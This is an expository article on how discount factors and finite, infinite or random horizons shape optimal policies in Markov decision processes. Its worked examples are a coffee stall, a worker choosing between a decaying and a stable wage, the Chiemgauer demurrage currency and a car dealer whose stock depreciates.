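# Discounted and undiscounted rewards: how a currency that loses value changes the best policy

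## What a discount factor and a horizon are

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a decision-maker gives to a reward that arrives later. Each step of delay multiplies the weight by the factor, so at a factor of 0.9 a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step from now and as 8.1 if two steps from now. A horizon is the number of steps over which the decision-maker counts rewards, and it can be finite or infinite. Economists, engineers and computer scientists use both to work out the best way to act in a series of choices where each affects the next.

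The standard model has a single kind of reward and one discount factor, but many real decisions involve rewards that lose value at different rates. A worker may earn part of a wage in a currency that inflation erodes and part in something that holds its value. A road agency spends money this year and cares about the condition of its roads decades from now. Each kind of reward then forms its own stream with its own discount factor. A stream is undiscounted, with a factor of 1, if its rewards count equally whenever they arrive. An agent with two streams that have different discount factors often has a different best policy from an agent whose rewards all keep their value, and the best policy can also depend on whether the horizon is finite.

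### A coffee stall as a decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. In Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), someone observes, say once a day, which of a finite number of states a system is in and picks an action from a finite list. The state and action together determine an immediate income and the probabilities of moving to each possible new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

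An imaginary coffee stall has one machine. Each morning the machine is either clean or clogged with limescale, and a clogged machine makes coffee slowly.

| Machine in the morning | Action | Income that day | Machine the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Open | 5 | Clean with probability 0.8, clogged with probability 0.2 |
| Clogged | Open | 3 | Clogged |
| Clogged | Close and descale | 0 | Clean |

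A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The owner has a choice only when the machine is clogged, so "always descale" and "never descale" are both complete policies. They are also stationary, because the choice depends on the current state and not on the date. "Descale, except in the last two days before the stall shuts for good" is a non-stationary policy.

### Three ways to score an endless series of rewards

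To compare policies, the owner needs to turn each policy's sequence of incomes into one number. Suppose a policy brings in 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5 and so on forever.

The most obvious score is the total reward, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, where r₀ is the income on the first day and r₁ the income on the next. If income averages 4 a day, the total is 12 after three days and 1,200 after three hundred, and it eventually passes any limit. The total of the series 1, 1, 1, … also grows without limit, so the infinite totals don't show which series is better. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reviews how software that learns from rewards should score them. It does not compare policies whose totals are infinite.

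The discounted sum gets round this by shrinking the later terms:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which must be less than 1. Each block of 3, 4, 5 has γ³ times the weight of the block before it, so the series sums to (3 + 4γ + 5γ²) / (1 − γ³). At γ = 0.9 the sum is 10.65 / 0.271, or about 39.3. At γ = 0.99 it is about 399.3.

The average reward, which the technical literature also calls the gain, is the reward per step in the long run:

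g = the limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n as n grows

The average g is 4 for both 3, 4, 5 repeated and 5, 4, 3 repeated. The discounted sum at 0.9 is higher for the second series, at 40.7, because the largest payment comes first. A thousand days of zero income before either series starts would still leave the average at 4. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) criticize the average for this in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that it makes the early phase of a process irrelevant, so several policies can tie for best even though some of them waste a good deal at the start.

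As γ approaches 1, the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average. For the discounted sums above, this product is 3.93 at γ = 0.9 and 3.993 at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher give this limit as a general relation for any stationary policy.

### How many steps a discount factor covers

A constant reward r at every step has a simple discounted value. Write V = r + γr + γ²r + …, multiply both sides by γ, and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except V − γV = r, so

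V = r / (1 − γ)

A steady 4 a day is therefore worth 40 at γ = 0.9 and 400 at γ = 0.99, close to the figures for the series that averages 4. In general, an endless steady income is worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) days of the same income undiscounted. This number is a rough effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

It is only rough, because the weights shrink but never reach zero. At γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest. Other definitions give quite different numbers. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses ln(1/2) / ln γ, the number of steps that carry half the weight, which is about 6.6 at γ = 0.9 and 69 at 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the analyst choose a share ε of the weight to leave out and counts the steps needed to cover the rest. With ε at 1%, this comes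 to 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. Under any of these definitions, the effective horizon stays the same length as time passes, so the agent has as many steps that matter ahead of it on day 500 as on day 0.

An infinite discounted problem is very close to a long finite one when rewards are bounded. Dewanto and Gallagher show that if no reward exceeds r_max, the rewards after the first τ steps can add at most γ^τ · r_max / (1 − γ) to the discounted sum. For the 3, 4, 5 series at γ = 0.9, the sum of the first 59 discounted rewards is within 0.1 of the infinite sum.

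### Impatience, a chance of stopping, or a convenience

The same γ can stand for three different things, and it matters which one an analyst has in mind.

The oldest interpretation of a discount factor is impatience, broadly understood to include interest and inflation. Some people prefer rewards now. Money also earns interest, and Dewanto and Gallagher translate a discount factor into an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ. A yearly factor of 0.95 corresponds to about 5.3%, so a sum of 100 grows to 105.3 in a year, and a promise of 105.3 next year is worth 100 today. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, says the argument from interest requires that the recipient can somehow invest the reward. Money is easy to invest, but many other things people care about cannot be invested, or not obviously.

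A discount factor can also describe a chance of stopping. Suppose the landlord ends the stall's lease each night with probability 1 − γ, whatever the owner does. The stall is then still trading k days from now with probability γ^k, so that day's income contributes γ^k times its amount to the owner's expected total. This total equals the discounted sum, even though the owner values later income as much as income today. At γ = 0.9, the lease has a 10% chance of ending each night and the stall trades for 10 days on average, which is the effective horizon.

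An engineer can use this reading to choose γ. Reinhardt and colleagues consider an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so γ^175200 = 0.7, which gives a γ of roughly 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 56 years. The meaning of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. With hourly steps, a factor of 0.99 would describe a plant that lasts a hundred hours on average, or about four days.

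Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ may misdescribe cases in which the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. If a clogged machine were more likely to burn out and ruin the business, descaling would help the stall last longer, and a fixed γ would not account for that benefit.

Very often, though, neither explanation applies, and γ is there to keep the sum finite. Dewanto and Gallagher call such discounting artificial because the factor is part of the solution method, not the problem. The usual way to find the best policy is to guess how much each state is worth and improve the guess in repeated rounds. Discounting helps by guaranteeing that each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Reinhardt and colleagues find this justification unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain what the factor means.

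The coffee stall bears out their complaint. Let C be the discounted value of starting with a clean machine and S the value of starting with a clogged one, under the policy "always descale". Descaling earns nothing today and gives a clean machine tomorrow, so S = γC. A clean machine earns 5 today and then stays clean or clogs up:

C = 5 + γ(0.8C + 0.2S)

Equations like these, which relate a state's value to the values of the states that may follow it, are called Bellman equations. Solving the pair gives S = 5γ / ((1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)). Under "never descale", a clogged machine earns 3 a day forever, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). Descaling is better when 5γ is greater than 3(1 + 0.2γ), which means γ is above 15/22, or about 0.68.

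At γ = 0.9 the owner should descale, because descaling is worth 38.1 and carrying on is worth 30. At γ = 0.5 the owner should carry on, because descaling is worth 4.5 and carrying on is worth 6. This is sensible if γ is the chance of keeping the lease each night, since a day of maintenance loses more than it can be expected to earn back when the nightly chance of losing the stall is above about 32%. But an owner with a secure lease and no impatience, who chose 0.5 only to keep the sum finite, would get the wrong answer. In the long run, descaling has an average reward of about 4.17 a day, while never descaling brings in 3 a day once the machine has clogged.

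### When the number of steps is fixed

Now suppose the stall will close for good on a date the owner knows. The owner then has a fixed number of finite incomes to add up, so the total is finite without a discount. The horizon and the discount factor are separate choices, so an analyst may still apply a discount, for instance to reflect interest over a ten-year contract.

The best action can now depend on how many days remain. One can see this by working backwards from the last day with a clogged machine and no discount:

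- With one day left, opening earns 3 and descaling earns 0, so the owner should open.
- With two days left, opening on both earns 6. Descaling today and opening with a clean machine tomorrow earns 5. The owner should still open.
- With three days left, opening on all three earns 9. Descaling today leaves two days that start with a clean machine, worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 9.6, and so the owner should descale.

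Descaling is also best with four or more days left. The best action for a clogged machine therefore changes two days before the end, even though the machine, prices and probabilities stay the same. Dewanto and Gallagher give two everyday examples. A person with a week to live would probably not act like a person with ten years, and a basketball player should try a shot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. The owner's policy must therefore depend on the number of days left as well as the state of the machine. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, the policy needs no other information as long as the decision-maker can observe the state fully and the score is a sum of separate daily amounts.

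Some tasks are certain to end, but the number of steps they will take isn't known in advance. For example, a robot may search for a route to a goal that it will eventually reach. If rewards and penalties stop when it arrives, their total can be finite without a discount.

### Why a single discount factor allows a stationary policy

With an infinite horizon there is no countdown, because the owner has the same endless future ahead on day 100 as on day 0. Seen from day 0, the incomes from day 100 onwards have the weights γ¹⁰⁰, γ¹⁰¹, γ¹⁰² and so on, which are the original weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, each multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number does not change which one is best, so if descaling a clogged machine is best on day 0, it is also best on day 100.

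The uncertain lease works in the same way. If a stall has a 10% risk of closing each night, its expected remaining trade is still ten days after it has survived a hundred nights, whereas a stall with a known closing date has a hundred fewer days left. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, states the general result that with finitely many states and actions, fixed probabilities and rewards, and an infinite horizon, there is always a stationary policy that does as well as any other, under both the discounted sum and the average. With a finite horizon, there may be no such policy.

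The agent is also time-consistent, by the same argument about proportions: when the date comes, it still prefers what it planned earlier, if it has learned nothing new. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes this property of fixed weights. Present bias, the extra weight people often put on the present, destroys it. All of this assumes one γ for all rewards. If two reward streams have factors of 0.9 and 1, there is no common multiplier to take out, since by day 100 the weight on the first has fallen to about 0.00003 while the weight on the second is still 1. The best policy may then have to change with the date, even though the horizon is infinite.

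## A worker choosing between a wage that loses value and one that does not

A worker has offers from two employers and cares only about what the wages will buy. Job A pays 10 a period in a currency whose buying power falls by a tenth every period. Its wage buys 10 units of goods in period 0, 9 in period 1, 8.1 in period 2, and 10 × 0.9^t in period t. Job B pays 4 a period in a currency that holds its value. The worker spends each wage on receipt, before it can lose more value, and values a unit of goods equally in every period.

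The discount factor of 0.9 therefore comes from the currency, not the worker's preferences. Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of objectives that combine several ways of scoring, that any cost which shrinks at a steady exponential rate also produces a discounted sum. Their example is computer components, whose prices have fallen in this way. These prices fall at a rate unrelated to the interest rate, so a firm that cares about both has two discount factors in one problem.

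The worker's choice is difficult only because Job A's wage is discounted and Job B's is not. If both currencies held their value, Job A would pay 10 in every period and Job B would pay 4. If both lost a tenth of their value each period, Job A would still pay two and a half times as much as Job B in every period. In either case, Job A would be the better job over any horizon.

### Free to change jobs every period

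Suppose first that the worker can choose again each period at no cost. Job A's wage buys 4.30 in period 8 and 3.87 in period 9. The best policy is to take A in periods 0 through 8 and B from then on.

For other wages, let a be the starting wage in the decaying currency, γ its discount factor and b the stable wage. The worker should take A as long as aγ^t is greater than b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

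t < ln(a/b) / ln(1/γ)

With a = 10, b = 4 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.916/0.105, or about 8.70, so the first period in Job B is the next whole number, 9. Doubling Job A's starting wage to 20 delays the move only to period 16, because a wage that falls by a tenth each period halves in about 6.6 periods. The discount factor has a much larger effect. The worker moves to Job B in period 92 if γ = 0.99 and in period 2 if γ = 0.5.

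This policy is not stationary, because the worker has the same two offers at the same nominal wages in periods 8 and 9 but chooses differently because of the date. If the state includes the price level, the worker can instead follow a single unchanging rule, "take whichever wage buys more today." Feinberg and Shwartz use a similar device more generally, treating each pair of a state and a date as a new state, which turns a problem with several discount factors into an ordinary one with a single factor. The worker still has to know the date, or something that reveals it.

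Although the worker's policy changes with the date, the worker is time-consistent. In period 0 the worker plans to leave in period 9, and in period 9 the worker still wants to leave.

The horizon does not affect the policy here either. Today's job has no effect on tomorrow's offers, so the worker can decide each period separately. A worker with five periods spends all of them in A, while one with 500 spends nine in A and 491 in B. Other decision problems also have optimal policies that change at first and then settle. Carmon and Shwartz prove in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* that, for a certain class of discount functions, some optimal policy is stationary from a fixed date onwards.

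### One contract for a fixed number of periods

Now suppose the worker must choose one job and keep it for T periods. Job A pays 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … for T terms, which adds up to 100(1 − 0.9^T). Job B pays 4T. The last column below shows what a worker free to switch jobs would earn.

| Periods | A throughout | B throughout | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.95 | 20 | 40.95 |
| 9 | 61.26 | 36 | 61.26 |
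| 15 | 79.41 | 60 | 85.26 |
| 22 | 90.15 | 88 | 113.26 |
| 23 | 91.14 | 92 | 117.26 |
| 40 | 98.52 | 160 | 185.26 |

Job A is better for contracts of up to 22 periods, and Job B is better for longer ones. Job A's lead is largest after nine periods, at 25.26, which is when a worker free to switch jobs would leave. Each later period reduces the lead, which is gone after another 14. Someone with a 22-period contract is right to choose A even though the last wage will buy only 1.09, because the early wages more than make up for the low later ones.

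Job A's wage is worth less than Job B's from period 9 onward, but a worker earns less in total from Job A only if the job lasts at least 23 periods.

### One contract that never ends

Job A's total never exceeds 100, even if the contract runs forever. A wage that starts at a and shrinks by a factor of γ each period pays at most a/(1 − γ) in total, while a stable wage of b pays bT over T periods, which has no upper limit. Job B is therefore ahead by the time T reaches a/(b(1 − γ)) at the latest. For a stable wage of 4, this formula gives 25 periods, slightly more than the actual 23.

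The argument works for any positive stable wage. If Job B pays 0.01 a period, its total earnings take about 10,000 periods to catch up with Job A's, but over an endless horizon Job B earns more. Raising Job A's pay only delays this. If the decaying wage were a million times higher, Job B's total would still overtake Job A's after about ten billion periods.

This is very strange advice for an individual. After 44 periods, Job A has paid a total of about 99, while a job with a stable wage of 0.01 per period has paid 0.44. If a period is a month, the worker has to wait about 833 years for the second job to pay more in total.

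Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, concedes that an infinite planning horizon is unrealistic but uses it as an approximation. He studies people who play the same game many times, and he avoids a known last round because nobody in it has to fear retaliation. Threats about that round are therefore not credible, which undermines the threats in the round before, and so on back to the start. An infinite horizon removes this effect. For the worker, though, the length of the contract determines which job is better, so an approximation that leaves it out can give the wrong answer. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* raise the question of which horizon better models people who have finite lives but do not perceive the distant future as relevant. For a person offered a stable wage of 0.01, the finite horizon is clearly the better model.

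The case for the endless verdict is stronger if each period stands for a generation, because there is no obvious reason to count the ten-thousandth generation for less than the first. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting the welfare of future generations "ethically indefensible", in a passage that *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) cites as a starting point. But choosing 0.01 means that the first generation lives on a thousandth of what it could have had, and no amount of hardship in the early generations could reverse the ranking. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) proposes that such choices should not depend only on the present or only on the future. She finds that discounted sums, long-run averages and the overtaking criterion all fail this requirement.

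The ranking of the two wages over an endless job is useful in practice only if it settles within the time a person expects to work. With a stable wage of 4, the ranking already holds at 23 periods, so it is a fair guide for anyone who expects to work much longer than that. With a stable wage of 0.01, it takes too long to settle to be useful to almost anyone.

### Free choice with no end

Combining free choice with an endless horizon creates a different problem, because totals can no longer rank some policies. The total is infinite for nine periods of A followed by B forever, for B throughout, and for a million periods of A followed by B forever, although the first policy is obviously the best of the three.

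Economists faced the same problem when they compared infinite paths of national consumption. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* credits the solution, the overtaking criterion, to Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi, who both proposed it in 1965, and says David Gale refined it in 1967. The criterion compares running totals after T periods, as T grows, instead of infinite totals. One policy is better than another if, from some period onwards, its running total is always ahead by more than some fixed positive amount.

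A worker who starts in A leads a worker who starts in B by 6 after one period and by 25.26 after nine. If the first worker then moves to B, both earn 4 per period and the lead stays at 25.26, so nine periods of A followed by B is better than starting in B. Moving one period earlier would earn the worker 0.30 less in total, and moving one period later would earn 0.13 less. No other policy can move ahead, because this one takes the higher wage in every period.

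The average reward, by contrast, is 4 for all these policies, even for a worker who stays in A for a million periods before moving and is by then almost four million behind a colleague who took B from the start. Reinhardt and colleagues point out that the average ignores this loss, and Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, calls this the standard criticism of the average. A smaller example in *Repeated Games* shows how three of the scores differ. Someone can either lose 1 now and gain 2 next period, with nothing afterwards, or do nothing. The first option is better by the overtaking criterion, the two have equal averages, and the discounted sum is higher for the first only if the discount factor is above 0.5.

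The overtaking criterion has its own weakness, because sometimes neither policy overtakes the other. Jonsson gives a case in which one choice yields 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other yields a single payment of c followed by the same sequence. With c = 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the first alternates forever between 1 ahead and 1 behind. The lead keeps switching in this way for any c between 0 and 2.

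Two methods can break such a deadlock. The first, average overtaking, averages the leads over time. In Jonsson's example the average lead is 1 − c, so the first choice is better if c is below 1. The second, which Jonsson and Voorneveld develop, applies one common discount factor to both streams and finds what the difference between them approaches as that factor rises towards 1. For the worker, an extra factor of 0.99 on both wages cuts the lead from 25.26 to 24.68, and the lead returns to 25.26 as the factor approaches 1. All three methods rank the worker's two wages in the same order.

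Rubinstein also proves that no formula can score every stream so that the overtaking criterion always favours the stream with the higher score. A steady wage plus a one-off bonus of 1 in the first period must score higher than the same wage without the bonus, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Any higher steady wage must score above the whole gap, so the gaps for different wages cannot overlap. There are uncountably many possible wages, but only countably many non-overlapping gaps fit on the number line. An analyst who uses the criterion therefore has to compare streams in pairs.

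### One contract with an unknown end

Most jobs end eventually, but not after a fixed number of periods. Suppose the worker again has to pick one job and can't switch, and after each period either job continues with probability p. The worker then receives the wage in period t with probability p^t. Job A's expected total is 10/(1 − 0.9p) and Job B's is 4/(1 − p).

At p = 0.9, Job A is better, with 52.6 against 40. At p = 0.95, Job B is better, with 80 against 69. The two are equal at

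p = (a − b) / (a − γb) = 6/6.4 = 0.9375

where each has an expected total of 64. At that value of p the work lasts 16 periods on average, so B is the better choice once the expected length exceeds 16.

This is well below the 23 periods that Job B needed when the length was certain. A contract of exactly 16 periods would pay 81.5 in Job A and 64 in Job B. Uncertainty about the length lowers Job A's expected pay by 17.5 because its total levels off. Working longer than expected adds little, while stopping early loses wages that were still valuable. Job B's total rises by the same amount each period, so the gains from long spells offset the losses from short ones.

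Spells also vary widely around the average of 16 periods. At p = 0.9375, only about 24% last the 23 periods or more that Job B needs to pay more in total than Job A. In the other 76%, the worker would have earned more in Job A, although the two jobs have the same expected total. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the link between discounting and a random end back to Cyrus Derman's work in 1970, and notes that the two are equivalent only in expectation. A worker who dislikes risk, or who has rent to pay in a short spell, has good reason to consider more than the expected total.

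People may also behave differently in a game that can end at random than in one whose payoffs shrink. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the standard version, each round led to another with probability 0.75. In a second version, players had four guaranteed rounds, with payoffs shrinking to 0.75 of their previous value each round, after which the game could end at random. In theory, risk-neutral players can sustain cooperation under the same conditions in both versions. Yet players cooperated more in the standard version, and more of them always defected in the second. This is only indirect evidence about job choices, since the players had to guess what a partner would do, and the second version also lasted longer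 on average.

Job A's own factor of 0.9 can be treated as another chance of ending only if the worker has to choose each period without finding out whether Job A's employer has closed. Suppose Job A paid 10 in stable money but its employer had a 10% chance of closing after each period. The expected wage in period t would still be 10 × 0.9^t. But a worker who knew the employer was open and was free to switch would stay, because the job would still pay 10. With a decaying currency, the worker leaves in period 9. Shwartz reaches a general conclusion of this kind in *Death and Discounting*. A single discount factor can describe a random lifetime, but a sum of streams with different factors describes a process in which the decision-maker has only partial information, and not, in general, one with several time scales.

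### How far the choice binds the worker

In all these variants, the horizon matters only as far as today's choice limits later ones. A worker who can move freely should take A for the first nine periods whether the work lasts nine periods, nine hundred or forever, even if it may end at random. A worker bound by a contract has to judge all the periods together, so the best choice depends on how many there are and how certain that number is.

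A cost of moving puts the worker between these extremes. If leaving Job A has a one-time cost of 10, period 9 is still the best time to move, if the worker moves at all, because the cost is the same in every period. But the move pays only if enough periods remain to recover the cost. Over 17 periods, staying in A earns 83.32 and moving earns 83.26 after the cost, so the worker should stay. Over 18 periods, the figures are 84.99 and 87.26, so the worker should move. If the work continues indefinitely, starting in A and moving later is worthwhile as long as the move costs less than 25.26, which is how much more the worker earns from nine periods in A than from nine in B. If moving costs more, the worker should take B from the start.

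## Cars and money that lose value after they are earned

The worker in the two-wage example spent each wage on payday, so a wage lost value only if it was paid later. Many rewards instead lose value after they are received, which is called depreciation. A car may be worth 10,000 on the day it arrives, whether that is this year or in five years, and then lose value for as long as the owner keeps it.

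Let γ be the share of value that remains after one step. If a reward's value depends on when it is paid, a reward of r paid at step k is worth γ^k · r, even if the recipient spends it immediately. If money instead loses value after it is earned, the same reward is worth r at step k and γ^(n−k) · r at a later step n. Inflation causes both losses, since a fixed wage buys less on each later payday and savings buy less the longer they are held. Some local currencies charge a fee for holding money, which causes only the loss after payment.

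### Money with a holding charge

*Chiemgauer Complementary Currency* (Gelleri and Stodder, 2021) describes the rules of the Chiemgauer, a currency that has circulated in part of Bavaria since 2003. Shops accept one Chiemgauer in place of one euro. Until 2015, anyone holding a note had to buy a sticker every quarter to keep it valid. Each sticker cost 2% of the note's face value, which added up to 8% a year. The charge later fell to 6% a year.

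A shop that took in 100 Chiemgauer could buy 100 euros' worth of local goods with them that day, whether it was 2005 or 2010. Apart from euro inflation, the date of payment made no difference to what the money could buy. But a shop that kept the notes for a year had to pay 8% of their value for stickers to keep them valid.

A factor of 0.98 a quarter closely approximates the old charge. Over a year it removes 7.8% of a holding, while four stickers cost 8%. Also, only the person holding a paper note on a fixed date pays the charge, so someone who receives a note just after that date and spends it before the next one pays nothing. Electronic accounts have no charge for the first 90 days under the current rules.

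The idea of money that loses value comes from Silvio Gesell (1862–1930), a German-Argentinian writer on money. He argued that people with cash can wait to trade, but people with goods to sell cannot, because goods rust and rot. He wanted cash to lose about 0.1% of its value a week so that its holders would spend it. Rösl (2006) rejects this argument in *Regional currencies in Germany*, a discussion paper from the German central bank. He calculates the yearly cost of holding money as the real interest rate plus inflation plus the holding charge. With 3% interest, 2% inflation and the 12% charge of one local currency, the Kann Was, the cost is 17%, compared with 5% for ordinary cash. In his model, people respond by holding 5/17 as much money and passing it on 3.4 times as fast. These effects cancel out, so the charge does not raise spending in the long run.

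Gelleri, who founded the Chiemgauer, and Stodder calculate that the currency changed hands about four times in 2019, more than three times as often as the euro. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the holding charge, because consumers cannot change Chiemgauer back into euros and businesses pay 5% plus tax to do so. Both would therefore have a reason to spend them even without the charge. *Does Demurrage matter for Complementary Currencies?* finds that the level of demurrage, the usual name for a holding charge, does not seem crucial to how much people use a currency or how fast it circulates.

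### A dealer with a growing stock of cars

Chiemgauer holders can avoid the charge by spending them, but *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) studies an agent that keeps everything it earns. In the paper's example, an employee of a used-car dealership repeatedly chooses which of two markets to visit for the next car. One market has more valuable cars, but the employee is less likely to find one there on any given day. Every car loses value at the same rate once it is in stock. The employee's score counts the value of the whole stock at every step, with a discount factor λ (lambda) on later steps.

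Depreciation has no effect on how much risk the employee should take. Dohmen and Trivedi describe two plausible but incorrect guesses, that fast depreciation encourages riskier trips and that slow depreciation does so by making delays matter less.

To see why, number the steps from 1 and let rₙ be the value of the cars that arrive at step n. The stock at step n is then worth

Sₙ = rₙ + γrₙ₋₁ + γ²rₙ₋₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r₁

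and the score is S₁ + λS₂ + λ²S₃ + …

Now follow a single car that arrives at step k with a value of r. It adds r to the stock at that step, with weight λ^(k−1). One step later it adds γr with weight λ^k, and a step after that γ²r with weight λ^(k+1). Over its whole life it contributes

λ^(k−1) · r · (1 + λγ + (λγ)² + …) = λ^(k−1) · r / (1 − λγ)

The first part, λ^(k−1) · r, is what the car would contribute to an ordinary discounted sum. The division by 1 − λγ is the same for every car, whenever it arrives. Adding up all the cars gives

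value of the shrinking stock = V / (1 − λγ)

where V is the ordinary discounted sum r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + … Rearranging an infinite sum is not always safe. Dohmen and Trivedi justify it with Mertens' theorem, a standard result about multiplying two series, which applies here because both series converge absolutely.

For rewards of 3, 4, 5 repeated forever, the ordinary discounted sum at λ = 0.9 is 39.3. If the rewards keep 80% of their value each step, the stock is worth 3, then 6.4, then 10.12, and so on. The discounted value of this stock is 39.3 / (1 − 0.72), or about 140.4. For 5, 4, 3 repeated forever, the figures are 40.7 and 145.4, so the second series is better on both measures.

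The identity holds for every sequence of rewards, so it also holds for the expected value of every policy. Depreciation multiplies all those values by the same positive number, so the agent can ignore it when finding the best policy. As with ordinary discounting, some stationary policy is always optimal.

Dohmen and Trivedi plot a case with λ = 0.5 in which, each day, the first market offers cars worth 5 with probability 1/2 and the second offers cars worth 7 with probability 1/4. Suppose the drive out takes a day and the employee is back the day after buying. The table shows the value of always visiting each market, starting from the dealership.

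| Value kept each day (γ) | Multiplier | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.11 |

The employee should choose the first market whether cars become worthless overnight or keep their value forever. The discount factor λ can still change the choice. If cars in the second market were worth 8.8, the first market would be better at λ = 0.5 and the second at λ = 0.9, for any rate of depreciation.

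Counting the whole stock at every step counts the same car many times. This suits a rental firm whose cars bring in money each day in proportion to their value, but a dealer sells each car only once. Dohmen and Trivedi also offer an interpretation that fits the dealer better, in which the business has a constant chance of 1 − λ of closing after each step, and the score is proportional to the expected value of the stock when it closes.

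### The long-run average

The employee could instead aim for the highest average stock value over an endless future. If V now stands for the ordinary average reward, Dohmen and Trivedi show that the average value of the shrinking stock is

V / (1 − γ)

Each car contributes r + γr + γ²r + …, or r / (1 − γ), over its life. An average over the first n steps leaves out what recently arrived cars will contribute later, but the total left out stays below a fixed limit, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, the repeating rewards 3, 4, 5 average 4, and at γ = 0.8 the value of the stock they build up averages 20.

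The calculation has to average the stock values at all steps so far. In their introduction, Dohmen and Trivedi instead divide only the latest stock value by the number of steps, a result that would shrink to zero over time, but their formal definition and proof use the correct average.

Every policy's value again changes by the same multiple, so the best policy stays the same. For λ close enough to 1, a single policy is best for both the discounted score and the average.

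### When only the final value counts

The result no longer holds if the agent cares only about what it owns on a fixed date. Someone saving for a deposit on a house, for example, may not care how much is in the account along the way. Dohmen and Trivedi do not cover this case, but under their formula for the stock, a reward from step k has a weight of γ^(T−k) at a final step T, so later rewards count for more.

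With γ = 0.9 and T = 10, a reward of 10 at step 1 is worth only 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87, by the end. A reward of 5 at step 10 is still worth 5, so the agent should prefer it. If both rewards kept their value, the agent should take the 10. The weight on a reward rises by a factor of 1/0.9 with each step, which is like having a discount factor of 1.11.

Suppose the coffee stall's machine is clogged with two days left, and the owner keeps all the takings until closing in money that loses half its value each day. Opening on both days leaves 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, while descaling first leaves 5, so the owner should descale. If the money holds its value, or if 0.5 is an ordinary discount on later income, the owner should instead open on both days. The same factor of 0.5 can therefore make maintenance more or less attractive, depending on whether it reduces the value of money already held or the weight given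 to later income.

A random closing date reverses the preference for late rewards. If the agent has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, it has only a 39% chance of reaching step 10 and earning the 5. At γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 at step 1 has an expected final value of 5.26, while the reward of 5 at step 10 has an expected final value of 1.02. The early reward is now better because, by the identity, the expected final value is a fixed multiple of the ordinary discounted sum.

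Maximizing the final value is not a usable goal without a closing date. An agent that can choose when to collect its one reward should always wait until the last step, so if there is no last step, it will never collect the reward.

### Two rates of depreciation

The identity also requires everything, including costs, to lose value at the same rate. If the dealer pays for cars with cash that would have kept its value, the cars and the cash are two reward streams that lose value at different rates.

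Dohmen and Trivedi use a single depreciation rate, but their identity applies to each reward stream separately. At λ = 0.95, a reward that keeps its value has a weight of 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20. A reward that keeps 80% of its value each step has a weight of 1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 4.17. The second reward must therefore be 4.8 times as large as the first to be worth the same.

Depreciation can change the best policy. Suppose a worker saves every wage, values total savings at each period, and can choose between a job that pays 10 per period in money that depreciates at this rate and one that pays 4 in durable money. Each period's wage is worth 41.7 in the first job and 80 in the second, before discounting for when it is earned. The worker should take the second job, although each wage from the first would be worth 200 if its money were durable too. Even if the first job's money kept 90%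 of its value each period, each wage would be worth only 69, which is still less than 80.

The worker should also take the second job from the start and never switch. Both wages have full value when the worker receives them, and both are discounted at the same rate for later dates, so their ranking never changes. In the earlier example, the worker had a reason to switch because the wage itself fell in value from one payday to the next. Two streams that depreciate at different rates can therefore have a stationary best policy, as long as both are discounted at the same rate for later dates.

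The worker's patience matters more than it did with a single rate, because an agent that puts little weight on the future has little reason to care how long its rewards last. At λ = 0.5, the weights are 2 for the durable wage and 1.67 for the depreciating one, so the larger wage is better even though it depreciates. With wages of 10 and 4 and a γ of 0.8 for the first, the durable wage becomes better once λ is above about 0.88.

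### When the agent can affect the rate

Dohmen and Trivedi note that their method does not settle what happens when the rate of depreciation depends on the state. If the rate depended only on what the agent had earned, such as a make of car that loses value quickly, giving each reward its own multiplier would be enough. The problem is harder when a later action changes the rate for everything already in stock.

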